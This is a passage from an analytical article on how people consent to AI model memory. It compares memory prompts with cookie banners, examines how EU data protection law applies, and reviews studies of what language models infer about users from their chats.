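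Participants protected themselves mainly by deciding what to type. They withheld identity numbers, bank details, home addresses and unpublished research, or deleted identifying details from a text before pasting it in. One rejected memory and wanted every task to be independent of the others. These habits can work well for a bank card number, but they do less to stop the assistant from drawing conclusions from harmless remarks, which also worried participants.

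Most wanted more control at every stage. They asked to approve a memory before the assistant saved it, to see which memories had shaped an answer, to get a warning when new information replaced old, to set an expiry date and to keep separate memories for separate parts of life. The assistants now offer versions of some of these controls. ChatGPT can list sources under an answer, both ChatGPT and Claude can keep a project's memory separate, and Gemini users can shorten the automatic deletion period for chats from 18 months to three. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page describes a step where users approve each memory before the assistant saves it.

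A control also has to be easy to notice. One participant wished for something like a browser's incognito window. OpenAI had already announced a similar feature, temporary chat, in February 2024, three months before it released GPT-4o, which some participants had used. Another participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

The interviews show that these misunderstandings exist, even among young people with technical training, but not how common they are. The paper doesn't include counts of how many participants held each view, and with only 18 people such counts would mean little. The researchers suspect that attitudes differ between countries and that Western users may be more cautious. ChatGPT's memory has since changed a good deal, probably in ways that make it harder for users to picture how it works.

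### Steering and misunderstood defaults

Neither these interviews nor Dash's study of donated ChatGPT data compared people who saw different memory prompts. Any estimate of how much a prompt's design affects people's choices therefore has to come from studies of cookie banners, where researchers could assign designs at random.

Those experiments' findings about steering very probably apply to memory too. A setting that is already on works like a pre-ticked box, and an off switch in the settings works like a "reject" button behind "Manage options". On the German shopping site, nearly everyone accepted when the boxes were pre-ticked, and almost no one did when they weren't. A memory default might have an even larger effect, because a banner shows people the choice, while many people may never open the memory settings. But more people may want memory than want marketing cookies, in which case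 the default would change fewer outcomes.

In its 2025 launch, OpenAI showed free users in Europe a prompt and upgraded free users elsewhere automatically. It could roughly estimate the default's effect by comparing how many of these users in each region ended up with recall, though the regions also differ in other ways. The release notes for the launch give no figures.

Adults in the United States can connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, and a related setting controls whether it asks each time before using them. Since 14 September 2026, ChatGPT has been able to use newly connected health data without asking each time, unless the user changes the setting or the action is sensitive. OpenAI justified the new default by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow this. If new users have the same preferences, up to three in ten will start with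 a setting they would not have picked. The 70% is hard to interpret because people who trust OpenAI and people who are tired of answering the same question would both click "allow".

Users can also misunderstand what happens by default with AI memory, as they do with cookies, and here there is at least some direct evidence. Some people in Zhang's study wrongly thought memory ended with the chat window, much as some Americans thought that closing a banner refused the cookies. People who believe they are already protected have no reason to look for a switch.

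### Asking once instead of hundreds of times

Consent fatigue, in the strict sense of being worn out by repeated requests, mostly doesn't carry over to assistant memory. Websites can show a person dozens of banners a week, but a user of two or three assistants might see only a handful of memory notices in a year. Someone who ignores one of these is unlikely to be worn out by the others, though they may have learned from cookie banners to dismiss such notices. In the French experiment, earlier banners influenced answers to later ones, but it is an open question whether years of clicking "accept" affect the answer to a memory prompt. Rational inattention can carry over, because even a single prompt may not seem worth reading.

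Consent fatigue could return if assistants asked about every memory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new memories should wait for the user to approve, edit or reject them, but they warn that extra control can also tire people out. If ChatGPT saved memories at the rate it did for Dash's participants, users would be asked to approve at most two or three a week on average, far fewer than the cookie banners they see. But ChatGPT's newer system keeps revising its notes in the background, and approving every revision would take much more effort. Approving a periodic summary would be easier, although users could miss things in it.

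Because assistants rarely ask about memory, one answer can last for years while the product changes. An American who left ChatGPT's memory on in 2024 had agreed to a list of notes, but under that same choice ChatGPT later began recalling past chats and then updating its memory continuously in the background. Cookie banners have this problem to a lesser degree because they reappear, at least when visitors delete the record of their last answer. A good memory design might ask again when the feature changes substantially, which would still be far less often than websites ask.

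### A benefit the user can see

A high acceptance rate for cookies is weak evidence that people want advertising, partly because the benefits of tracking go largely to someone else. This applies only partly to AI memory, because memory improves the service the user came for. Zhang's participants expected to save time, get answers closer to their needs and avoid retyping the same assignment. Some hoped for an assistant that felt like someone who knew them, and the researchers report that this sense of companionship often outweighed privacy concerns.

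In Farronato's experiment, the few people who chose cookies by type mostly wanted them for preferences and functions, not advertising. Memory used to plan a trip resembles those preference and functional cookies. If a provider also uses that memory to choose adverts, one switch covers both uses, and a user's agreement doesn't show which one they wanted.

Deliberately turning memory on is fairly good evidence that someone wants it, and much better evidence than leaving it on. The paying Europeans who enabled recall in 2025 had to find the setting, so they chose it deliberately. Most users of Claude and Gemini could have either turned memory on or just left it on.

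Users give up more by refusing memory than by refusing advertising cookies. A reader who rejects a newspaper's advertising cookies can usually still read the article, whereas a user who rejects memory gets a less capable assistant. The loss also grows over time as the assistant learns about the user's job, family and unfinished projects. Temporary chats reduce this loss by letting users keep memory on and exclude particular conversations, but only if they know when to use them.

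### Agreeing before the revealing conversation

People accept cookies before they know which pages they will visit, and this timing problem is more serious for memory. In March, Marta might gladly have let her assistant remember how she likes her letters. She had no reason to think about her back then. A general yes in March would also cover what she typed in April and anything else she might confide later.

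Temporary chats have the same problem, because the user has to choose one before typing anything, and a conversation about a cover letter can turn into one about why she left her last job. ChatGPT's locked chats, introduced in October 2026, help a little. OpenAI says that new messages in a locked chat don't personalise regular chats. It also says that locking doesn't remove anything ChatGPT has already remembered, and that permanently unlocking the chat can make the whole conversation available to memory again.

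Consent can also cover past conversations. When someone turns ChatGPT's memory back on, it can draw on the chats they had while it was off. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps conversations held while memory is paused out of memory even after it resumes, and opting in to sensitive topics applies only to future conversations. These rules make it much easier for users to know what they are agreeing to.

Of the three assistants, Claude best addresses the timing problem with its notice about sensitive topics. The user decides with a real example on the screen, so the question is easier to understand than a general request about health data would be. The notice still appears after the user has typed the information, and one answer covers religion and politics as well as health. It would be worth testing whether people read the notice more carefully than a cookie banner.

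### Checking whether the answer counted

The browser check that exposed ignored cookie refusals doesn't work for an assistant's memory, because that memory is stored on the provider's servers. One of Zhang's participants could delete a memory in the app but doubted that it would disappear from the company's database, and nothing on the participant's own device could have shown whether it did.

Outsiders can still audit how users are asked for consent. They could open new accounts in several countries, record the defaults and prompts, and count the clicks needed to refuse, much as Nouwens's team did with British cookie banners. This could show whether European users of Gemini see a consent screen.

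It is harder to test what happens after a user refuses memory. A researcher could tell an assistant an unusual fact, turn memory off and ask about the fact in a new chat. If the assistant gave the fact, the switch would have failed, but even if it didn't, the company might still hold the fact in the original chat. Requests for personal data, like those Dash's participants made, can reveal more, but the company being examined prepares the files.

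## Whether EU law requires consent for assistant memory

The EU has no law specific to assistant memory. Whether a provider needs consent depends on where it stores the memory, what the memory contains and how the provider uses it. Storing memory on the user's device probably requires consent unless the user asked for the memory. A provider can often use another legal basis for memory on its servers, though seldom when the memory concerns health or is used for advertising.

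### Memory on the user's device

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep memory mainly on their providers' servers, but some assistants keep it on the user's phone or computer. Zhang and Zhu give two examples. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and manage a calendar, remembers what it writes to the computer's disk, and some new smartphones have a built-in agent that memorises the user's instructions by default. Zhang and Zhu argue that the law can treat such memory like a cookie, because it meets three conditions of the cookie rule:

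- It consists of information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued guidelines on the rule's technical scope in 2023. Its definition covers personal and non-personal data, and JD Supra's *A cookie is not just a cookie* explains that it doesn't matter who stored the data, so even information the user saved counts.
- The information is on the user's terminal equipment, such as a phone or computer. A device that only relays communications is not terminal equipment.
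- Someone stores the information there or gains access to it. An assistant with memory does both, since it writes a note and reads it later.

Either storing information or gaining access to it would satisfy the third condition. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice* quotes the rule, which lists the two as alternatives. A passage in the Board's draft, reproduced in *Comments to the Guidelines 2/2023 on technical scope of Art. 5(3)*, adds that one party may store the information and another may read it.

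Zhang and Zhu's argument is weakest for an assistant whose notes never leave the phone. No company gains access to the notes, so the argument rests on storage alone. It probably still holds, because the software company's program wrote the notes and the rule has no exception for information that stays on the device. But a word processor that automatically saves a draft also stores information there, and nobody expects it to show a consent banner. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* warns that the Board's wide definitions may have unintended consequences, and notes that the revised guidelines of October 2024 changed little. Because the rule applies so broadly, most of the practical questions are about its exemptions.

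Assistants built into a phone's operating system raise a further difficulty, because they may be able to read messages or a calendar that belong to other apps, so it matters who counts as gaining access. In its comments on the draft guidelines, the privacy organisation noyb complained that the Board had hardly mentioned operating systems.

The cookie rule can also apply when a profile is stored on a server, if the assistant reads the user's device to build it. ChatGPT's optional Computer History, which records activity in a Mac's apps, is a likely example. The GDPR would then cover the profile itself.

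### When the user has asked for memory

In 2012 the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, explained how the exemption for explicitly requested services applies to common kinds of cookie. Without asking for consent, a site could remember a language the visitor had chosen by clicking a button, and could keep a visitor logged in for one session. Keeping the visitor logged in between sessions required consent, which the visitor could give by ticking a box marked "remember me".

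Suppose Marta, the teacher from the earlier examples, uses an assistant that keeps its notes on her laptop. If she types "Remember that I'm moving in June", she has requested the note. If she only asks for a cover letter and the assistant also saves that she dislikes long ones, the exemption is much harder to apply, because the assistant could have written the letter without keeping the note. In Dash's study of ChatGPT, only 4% of saved memories followed a detected request. A local assistant that behaved the same way would need a justification other than the user's request for most of its notes.

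The provider could reply that Marta requested an assistant with a memory, and that choosing what to remember is part of that service. This argument is persuasive if she turned memory on herself, but weak if memory was on by default, because then she explicitly requested only an assistant. It is weaker still if she can turn memory off, because the assistant can then work without it.

The Council's October 2026 position might help providers because, as Cornelißen summarises it, the exemption would cover a requested service "including its functions", and a provider could call memory one of those functions. Zhang and Zhu want lawmakers to go further and add a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of a law, applying the exemption to memory. They proposed it for Article 88a of the Commission's proposal, but the Council has deleted that article, according to Rijo. A recital would now have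 to support the exemptions in the ePrivacy Directive instead.

### A heavier burden for the more private design

Zhang and Zhu point out that, oddly, their argument can require consent for a note kept on a user's phone but not for the same note kept on a company's server. If a company's assistant notes that Marta prefers short letters and keeps the note on her phone, where the company never sees it, the company needs consent unless the exemption applies, because the cookie rule accepts no other legal basis. If another company keeps the same note on a server, where its staff might be able to read it, that company must satisfy only the GDPR, so it can try to rely on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent.

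This could discourage companies from choosing the more private design. The effect may be smaller than Zhang and Zhu fear, because a phone maker can ask for consent once, during set-up. Still, some people would refuse, and a competitor using the cloud might not have to ask them. The difference between the two designs is also largest for harmless facts, because a company that keeps health notes on its servers, such as those about Marta's back, will usually need explicit consent anyway.

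### One remembered fact and three uses for it

In March Marta's assistant saved "User is moving from Lisbon to Porto in June". The provider could use this note to give her better answers, to train its models or to choose adverts for removal firms. Each use needs its own legal basis under the GDPR, and the three most likely candidates fit them very differently:

| Use of the note | Contract | Legitimate interests | Consent |
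|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Plausible if she turned memory on, doubtful if it was on by default | Plausible if she would expect it and can easily stop it | Valid if she opts in |
| Training models | Poor fit | Possible, but disputed | Valid, but hard to undo in a trained model |
| Choosing adverts | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Needed |

A company can rely on contract as its legal basis only for processing personal data that is necessary to deliver the service. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU Court of Justice read this strictly, holding that the company must show it could not achieve the main purpose of the contract without the processing. The Court accepted that personalised content can be useful to users but doubted that it was necessary, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. Assistant providers have the same problem, because they let people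 turn memory off and keep using the assistant. The case is different when a user deliberately turns memory on, because remembering is then part of the service they asked for.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must meet three conditions, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) sets out for companies that collect training data from websites. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Giving users better answers would easily count as a legitimate interest. On necessity, a regulator might ask whether the assistant could keep less data, or keep it for a shorter time. The balance between the company's interest and the user's depends partly on what users reasonably expect, and some of the people Zhang, Ma and colleagues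 interviewed thought that memory ended with the chat window. A clear notice and an easy off switch would improve the provider's chances of meeting the conditions.

A memory setting that is on by default does not provide consent, for the same reason that a pre-ticked cookie box doesn't. This matters most for Google, which names consent as its legal basis but launched Gemini's memory in Europe already switched on. If users saw no consent screen, Google could not simply fall back on legitimate interests, because the Board rules out that change of basis.

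In their 2025 European privacy policies, OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on contract as the legal basis for providing their services, which presumably include memory. OpenAI relied on legitimate interests for training its models.

Contract is a poor legal basis for training because an assistant can answer Marta without learning from her chats. The Board accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can be a valid basis for developing AI models, provided the company passes all three steps. In May 2025 a German appeal court in Cologne declined to stop Meta from relying on this basis to train its AI on adults' public posts. Private conversations could well be treated more strictly, since people who post publicly know that strangers may read what they write.

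The law gives companies less room to use personal data for advertising without consent. The Irish data protection authority fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 after the Board rejected contract as a legal basis for personalised adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Six months later, the Court of Justice held in the Facebook case that, without consent, users' interests outweigh a social network's interest in such adverts. That reasoning does not depend on the data coming from a social network. If anything, people would be more surprised to see adverts based on what they have told an assistant.

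### When an ordinary fact reveals a sensitive one

For special-category data, such as the note about Marta's back, a commercial assistant's only realistic option is explicit consent. A note saying "User has back pain" clearly falls into this category, but it is harder to tell whether "User wants a flat in a building with a lift" does, because it doesn't mention health.

The Court of Justice answered much of this question in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and the authorities published the declarations online, including the name of each declarant's spouse or partner. That name is not special-category data by itself, but combined with the declarant's name it can reveal the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court therefore held that publishing it counted as processing special-category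 data, even though readers had to infer the orientation.

Two later rulings make the principle more relevant to inference. In the Facebook case, the Court said the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In October 2024, it ruled that customers' orders for medicines from a German pharmacist through Amazon were health data, even when the medicines were sold without a prescription, and even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else.

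Together, these cases suggest that a note about needing a lift is health data if it indicates a health problem with some probability. A note about a gluten-free diet might also be health data, and one about halal food could reveal a religion. Without a limit, this approach would cover nearly everything, because almost any detail of someone's life is weak evidence about their health or beliefs. The Court has not drawn a precise boundary. A sensible one might depend on how strongly the detail indicates the sensitive fact, but providers can't yet rely on that test.

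Anthropic's approach comes closest to what the rulings seem to require, since Claude leaves sensitive topics out of memory unless the user opts in. But a filter that recognises the word "back" could still miss the mention of a lift. A user who types "Remember that I have coeliac disease" comes close to explicitly consenting to that note, provided it is clear how the provider will use it. Turning on a general memory setting is much weaker evidence of consent, because the setting specifies neither the health data nor the purpose.

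### Rights over an inferred entry

An assistant may also save conclusions that the user never stated, such as "Marta likes brief answers". These are personal data too. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had brought the case because he wanted to see his marked exam script. The court found that both his answers and the examiner's comments were information about him.

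Marta can therefore request a copy of what the assistant has inferred about her. The Board's guidance on access requests expressly includes inferred data, such as credit scores. This works well for written entries, but much less well when the assistant draws a conclusion afresh each time, as it did when it planned her day in Porto around buildings with lifts. The provider can give her the chat that contains the plan, but there may be no separate record of the conclusion.

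A user can also have inaccurate data corrected. Loomba and Leong's memory system wrongly inferred that a user was no longer allergic to gluten. That is a false statement of fact, so the provider would have to correct it. An entry such as "User is impatient" is harder to correct because it is a judgment. In Nowak's case, the Court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so an exam candidate can't use the right to correction to replace wrong answers with better ones. A provider might similarly claim that an entry accurately records what its system inferred. That defence seems weak if the assistant then treats the entry as a fact about the user.

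Erasure applies, among other cases, when the provider no longer needs the data, when the user withdraws consent and no other basis remains, or when the processing was unlawful. But if the provider deletes only the entry, a background process may read the same chats again and reach the same conclusion. Marta needs a way to stop the processing as well, and what she has depends on the legal basis the provider chose:

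- Under consent, she can withdraw at any time.
- Under legitimate interests, she can object, and the provider must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh her interests.
- Under contract, she has no general right to object. She can use the off switch if there is one, or leave.

If the provider uses her memory for direct marketing, she can always object, and the provider has no grounds on which to refuse.

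Contract is therefore a convenient basis for providers, because they don't have to ask for consent and users can't object. The right to move data to a competitor applies under both contract and consent, but only to data the person provided, which in the Working Party's view excludes inferences. So Google's tool for importing a profile from another assistant can give Marta more than the law guarantees her.

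### What regulators have done about memory

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU and its Council, has addressed assistant memory directly. It administers a data protection treaty called Convention 108. In the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (May 2026), the treaty's committee named "persistent user profiling or behavioural inference" through memory and interaction history as a risk. It also warned of inadequate information and consent mechanisms for secondary uses, including personalisation.

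According to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026), the August version of the guidelines adds the risk that memory functions will keep conversations indefinitely. The committee also considers that a system can process personal data in its intermediate steps even if neither the input nor the output contains any, which could apply to conclusions that an assistant never writes down. The committee planned to adopt the guidelines in November 2026. They would interpret the treaty without adding obligations, so they could influence EU regulators but not bind them.

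In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. The decision concerned the service as a whole, so it does not settle which legal basis would suit memory in a general-purpose assistant.

### The Council's article on AI and legitimate interests

The Digital Omnibus could settle part of this question. Article 88c of the Commission's version would have recognised developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the conditions: the processing had to be necessary, the company had to balance its interests against people's rights, and people had to have an unconditional right to object.

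The member states first rejected this article and then revived it. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected in March 2026 that rules for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. By April the member states opposed the article outright in a compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This went further than the EU's data protection authorities had asked. Agence Europe reported that the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the idea in February, provided lawmakers added safeguards.

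Denmark regretted the deletion and complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that hardly any real simplification was left for AI. In September, noyb published a leaked draft in which the Irish presidency had brought the article back as Article 88bis, with German support. The article remained in the Council's position of 21 October. Germany voted against that position as a whole, mainly because it wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, according to Cornelißen.

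Under the new article, companies could process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The word "operate" matters for memory because it could cover fetching Marta's notes and using them in an answer. Companies already argue that legitimate interests cover such processing, but the article would give that argument explicit support in the GDPR.

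Critics and supporters disagree about how much of the present protection would remain. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the text "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even for chats people typed decades ago. Ströbele Romero reported that NGOs were calling the text a blanket permission. The European Trade Union Committee for Education objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that technology companies could exploit the data of students and educators. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, by contrast, said the agreement would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

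Cornelißen's reading is less alarming than noyb's, because the balancing test would still apply if the article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests. That seems the better reading of the wording Cornelißen describes. A provider could cite the article to show that its interest is legitimate, but would still have to show that the memory is necessary and that users' rights don't outweigh that interest. noyb may still be right to worry in practice, because the company does the balancing first and a user would have to challenge the result.

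Cornelißen and noyb also differ on the right to object. Cornelißen reads the Council's text as guaranteeing this right for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. If so, users could object to memory even where the provider relies on contract, which they generally can't do now. According to noyb, the text only refers to rights that already exist, so the reference changes nothing. Whether users could object in contract cases would depend largely on which reading the courts adopt.

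The article would help providers less with sensitive subjects such as health and religion. The Council would allow special-category data in AI systems only where it is incidental and residual. Companies that find such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers. Assistant memory hardly fits that description, because it is stored for reuse. A May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) explicitly excluded sensitive data collected through users' prompts. Even if the final law drops that exclusion, a provider that wants Marta's assistant to remember her back problem should probably still get her explicit consent.

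The article would change almost nothing for local memory, because the cookie rule would stay in the directive and still require consent. The same May draft would not let companies rely on legitimate interests where other laws explicitly require consent. The article could therefore widen the gap that Zhang and Zhu identified. A company that kept Marta's notes on its servers could more easily avoid asking her, while one that left them on her phone would still have to ask unless an exemption applied.

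The Omnibus could also make it harder to see what a provider has stored. Cornelißen reports that the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but that its announcement doesn't specify how far this would go. Dash's study of ChatGPT's memories depended on access requests. If companies could refuse requests made for research, outsiders would lose one of the few ways to check what an assistant has stored.

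## Whether people can consent to what is inferred about them

Users have to consent to an assistant's memory before the conversations from which it will draw conclusions about them. At that point, neither they nor the provider knows what those conclusions will be. An access request can show users what the assistant has stored about them, but only after it has been stored.

### Memory and inference in one email

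Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memory from inference. In their usage, memory is a fact that the system extracts from what a user typed, whether it copies the words or paraphrases them. An inference is a conclusion that the user never stated. (The product features called "memory" can hold both.)

In the paper's example, Alice wants help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. She mentions that she has woken up with a fever again and can still hand over some client work that evening. A system could extract three facts: she wants sick leave, she has had a fever more than once, and she has offered to finish a task while ill.

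In a second step, the system combines these facts with general knowledge about jobs and illness. It might conclude that she feels pressure to work while sick, which the illustration marks as 78% certain, and that she may have a continuing health problem. It could also guess her role in the company and how she gets on with her manager.

Alice can check the facts against her email, but the conclusions are harder to check because they can be wrong even if every fact is right. She may have had two unrelated infections, and she may like to leave her work tidy. Only she can correct the system, but she would first have to know what it had concluded.

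In practice the two are often mixed, as they were in the lists of ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied.

### Conclusions that nobody writes down

Marta's assistant wrote down its conclusion that she likes brief answers, so the provider could hold that entry back until she consents to it. Its conclusion that she needs a lift appeared only in the plan for Porto. The model reached that conclusion while producing the plan, so she had nothing to read beforehand and no entry to delete afterwards.

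A provider could make the model write out such conclusions first and ask the user about them. But the provider would then hold an explicit statement about Marta's health that it would not otherwise have created. Monteiro's team faced this problem because their study generated sensitive conclusions to show to people. They kept the conclusions inside the study's web application and collected one only if the participant chose to share it.

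### The argument that inference defeats notice

Several legal scholars and ethicists have argued that notice and consent can't work for inferences. Their argument, applied to assistants, has three steps:

1. To give informed consent, people need to know what information an organisation will process about them, and why.
2. Nobody can list an assistant's inferences at the time it asks for consent.
3. A notice given at that time therefore cannot tell people what they are agreeing to.

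The first step is close to the law, but "what information" can mean two things. The European Data Protection Board requires a notice to give the type of data and the purpose. A notice about "health information" used "to personalise answers" could meet that requirement without warning Marta that her assistant will work out which flats she can live in. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) considers such details rudimentary because they leave out the risk that the processing will harm people, which is what they most need to know.

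The second step depends partly on timing. Solove imagines a shopper who lets an online retailer track her in exchange for a 10% discount. She isn't looking for anything embarrassing that day, but she can't foresee everything she will look at later, or what the retailer's algorithms will infer from it. She is sure to get the discount right away, whereas any harm would come later and might not happen at all.

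Companies analyse data to find connections that are not obvious, often by comparing one person with many others. The shopper could therefore know all of her own data and still not know what it reveals. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, describe inferences that people "cannot predict, understand, or refute". The inability to predict them is the problem for consent given in advance. Being unable to understand or refute them makes it harder to put things right afterwards.

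Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) explain in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* why a very long notice describing every kind of conclusion a provider can imagine would fail. A simple notice leaves out details needed for accuracy, but those details would confuse even expert readers. They call this the transparency paradox. They add that companies keep finding new uses for data, which no notice written beforehand could include. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, admits to not knowing enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell.

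The argument is strong against the claim that a user who clicks "accept" has agreed to each later inference, but weaker against the claim that a user can consent to a type of inference and a use for it. How much that weakness matters depends on how far an assistant's inferences go beyond what people expect.

### How much one conversation gives away

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) measured what a model can recover from a single conversation. They used 240 simulated conversations, each starting from a profile from a US health survey. A Claude model played the person in the profile, with instructions to treat personal information as private and to stay vague about anything too sensitive. A GPT model played a supportive chatbot without seeing the profile.

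The GPT model then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and depression, with up to three guesses for each. It found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right for about seven of the 21 (33%), and at least one of its guesses was right for 8.5 (41%).

In the most extreme case, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes when any of its guesses counted, and 11 when only its first guess did. The resulting profile described a 43-year-old married mother who worked in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year but was no longer in therapy.

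The first-guess figures are more informative than the three-guess figures. One attribute, a distress score, has only three possible values, so three guesses are bound to include the right one. The study found that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive attribute, but this result also allows three guesses. The high count is less surprising given that the conversations were about mental health and the measure includes what people said as well as what the model inferred. Some correct guesses also needed little evidence, since a model that always guessed "straight" for sexual orientation would usually be right.

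Wang and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for about nine attributes in both, though the attributes differed. Users revealed how depressed they were in 86% of the simulated conversations but only 27% of the real ones, and revealed their sex in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about who they are.

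Longer conversations exposed only slightly more about people. Length explained about 4% of the variation, so keeping a chat short offers little protection. Distress made no measurable difference to how much was exposed.

The researchers conclude that agreeing once to terms of service isn't enough, because users can't be expected to foresee that a chat about sleep or work stress could reveal their psychiatric history, income or medication. Their results support the example of psychiatric history much better than those of income and medication. The model inferred mental health conditions in 234 conversations, but medication in only 12 and income in 8.

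### What people thought of the conclusions about them

Monteiro and colleagues studied real users with the Reflective Layer, a tool they built to read a person's exported ChatGPT history and show what a language model could infer from it. One model extracts facts from up to 100 recent conversations, using at most four of the user's messages from each. A stronger model then draws conclusions in six categories: identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Users can trace each conclusion to the messages behind it.

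Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States explored the tool for about 15 minutes. Each participant then picked one conclusion that stood out from every category, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining conclusion from that category. This should have given 12 conclusions per participant, or 216 in total, but one was missing, so participants rated 215 on five-point scales.

Afterwards, participants rated their interest at 4.33 on average, compared with 1.67 for feeling upset and 1.72 for feeling afraid. Their average comfort with the conclusions was 4.0, and one participant compared the tool to a journal. Interest and comfort were higher than one might expect, given that half of the conclusions were chosen because they were sensitive.

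Fourteen of the 18 participants, however, were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Participants disliked 22 conclusions that they considered inaccurate. They also disliked 15 that they considered accurate, including some about emotional subjects, gender identity and unpublished research. Another 23 seemed accurate but not useful for the system to know. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

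Participants were much less comfortable with conclusions that surprised them. Their average comfort rating was 4.82 for conclusions that were neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for those that were both. One woman didn't dispute the tool's suggestion that she might be socially isolated, but she was disturbed because she had not expected the system to be able to tell.

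The conclusions people minded most were often ones they had not foreseen, and those are the ones an advance notice is least likely to mention. This supports the argument about notice.

Participants also cared who would use a conclusion and what for. The table shows their average comfort out of five for all conclusions, and for the categories they were most and least willing to share:

| Who would use the conclusion | All | Interests | Relationships |
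|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to choose adverts | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Each question paired a recipient with a use, so the study can't show whether people objected more to advertisers or to advertising. About half of the participants also struggled to picture what the third kind of recipient would do.

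The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. People who will upload their chat history for $20 may also be less worried about privacy than others. Most importantly, the conclusions came from the researchers' tool, so they show what a similar system could infer about these people, but not what ChatGPT had inferred.

### Agreeing to a purpose without knowing the contents

A patient can validly consent to a blood test without knowing what it will find. Marta could likewise agree to let her assistant use whatever it concludes about her to improve its answers. EU law largely accepts this approach.

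Ratings from the Reflective Layer study give this reply some support. The largest effect on comfort in the study was the gap between the AI platform and everyone else. Even the nine participants with strong general concerns about privacy rated the platform's use 3.56 on average. People can evidently form a view about a purpose without reviewing every conclusion, and a separate question about advertising would concern a distinction they already make.

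But a blood test is much narrower than an assistant's memory. The doctor orders particular tests, and the patient can ask what they are for. Consent to memory for "better answers" would allow almost any inference, because nearly any fact about a person could improve some answer. A single yes would cover conclusions about both interests and relationships, although participants rated the platform's use of conclusions about their relationships a full point lower.

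Barocas and Nissenbaum also contrast online consent with consent in medical research, where an ethics board decides that a study's risks are reasonable before anyone receives a consent form. Consent is then one protection among several. With online data, they argue, it has often been the only one, so almost anything becomes permissible once the person agrees. On this view, consent to a purpose can be adequate if something else limits what an organisation may ask for.

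People may also have their own purpose for what they share. One participant brainstormed ideas for a class called "acting for business", and the tool concluded that they were interested in acting. Another pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Both wanted help with a task and were not describing themselves. A notice that mentions only the provider's purpose would not reveal this mismatch.

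### Asking again as the profile grows

If nobody can describe the conclusions at the start, the provider could ask for consent again once they exist. Monteiro and colleagues propose showing users each new conclusion with the messages that led to it, so that they can accept or reject it before the assistant uses it. Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a summary at the end of a conversation that separates what the user said from what a system could infer.

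Both proposals solve the timing problem for conclusions the system writes down. They also take effort, and Monteiro's team does not say how to balance reviewing each conclusion against setting a general preference that ignores the details.

A less obvious difficulty is that the profile changes what people say later. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied this with 300 simulated users whose 24 attributes came from US census records. Each user went through 80 conversations with an assistant twice, and the only difference was whether the assistant could see its notes on earlier conversations. Both times, the system wrote a summary after every conversation, and a model later tried to infer the user's attributes from all the summaries.

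Averaged over four assistant models, 59.3% of the attributes were guessed correctly from the final record when the assistant used its notes, and 53.3% when it didn't. These percentages give less weight to closely related attributes, such as personal and household income. Some of the guesses would have been right anyway because the answers are common, so the six-point difference matters more than either percentage. The difference also grew over time, even though users wrote fewer words when the assistant used its notes.

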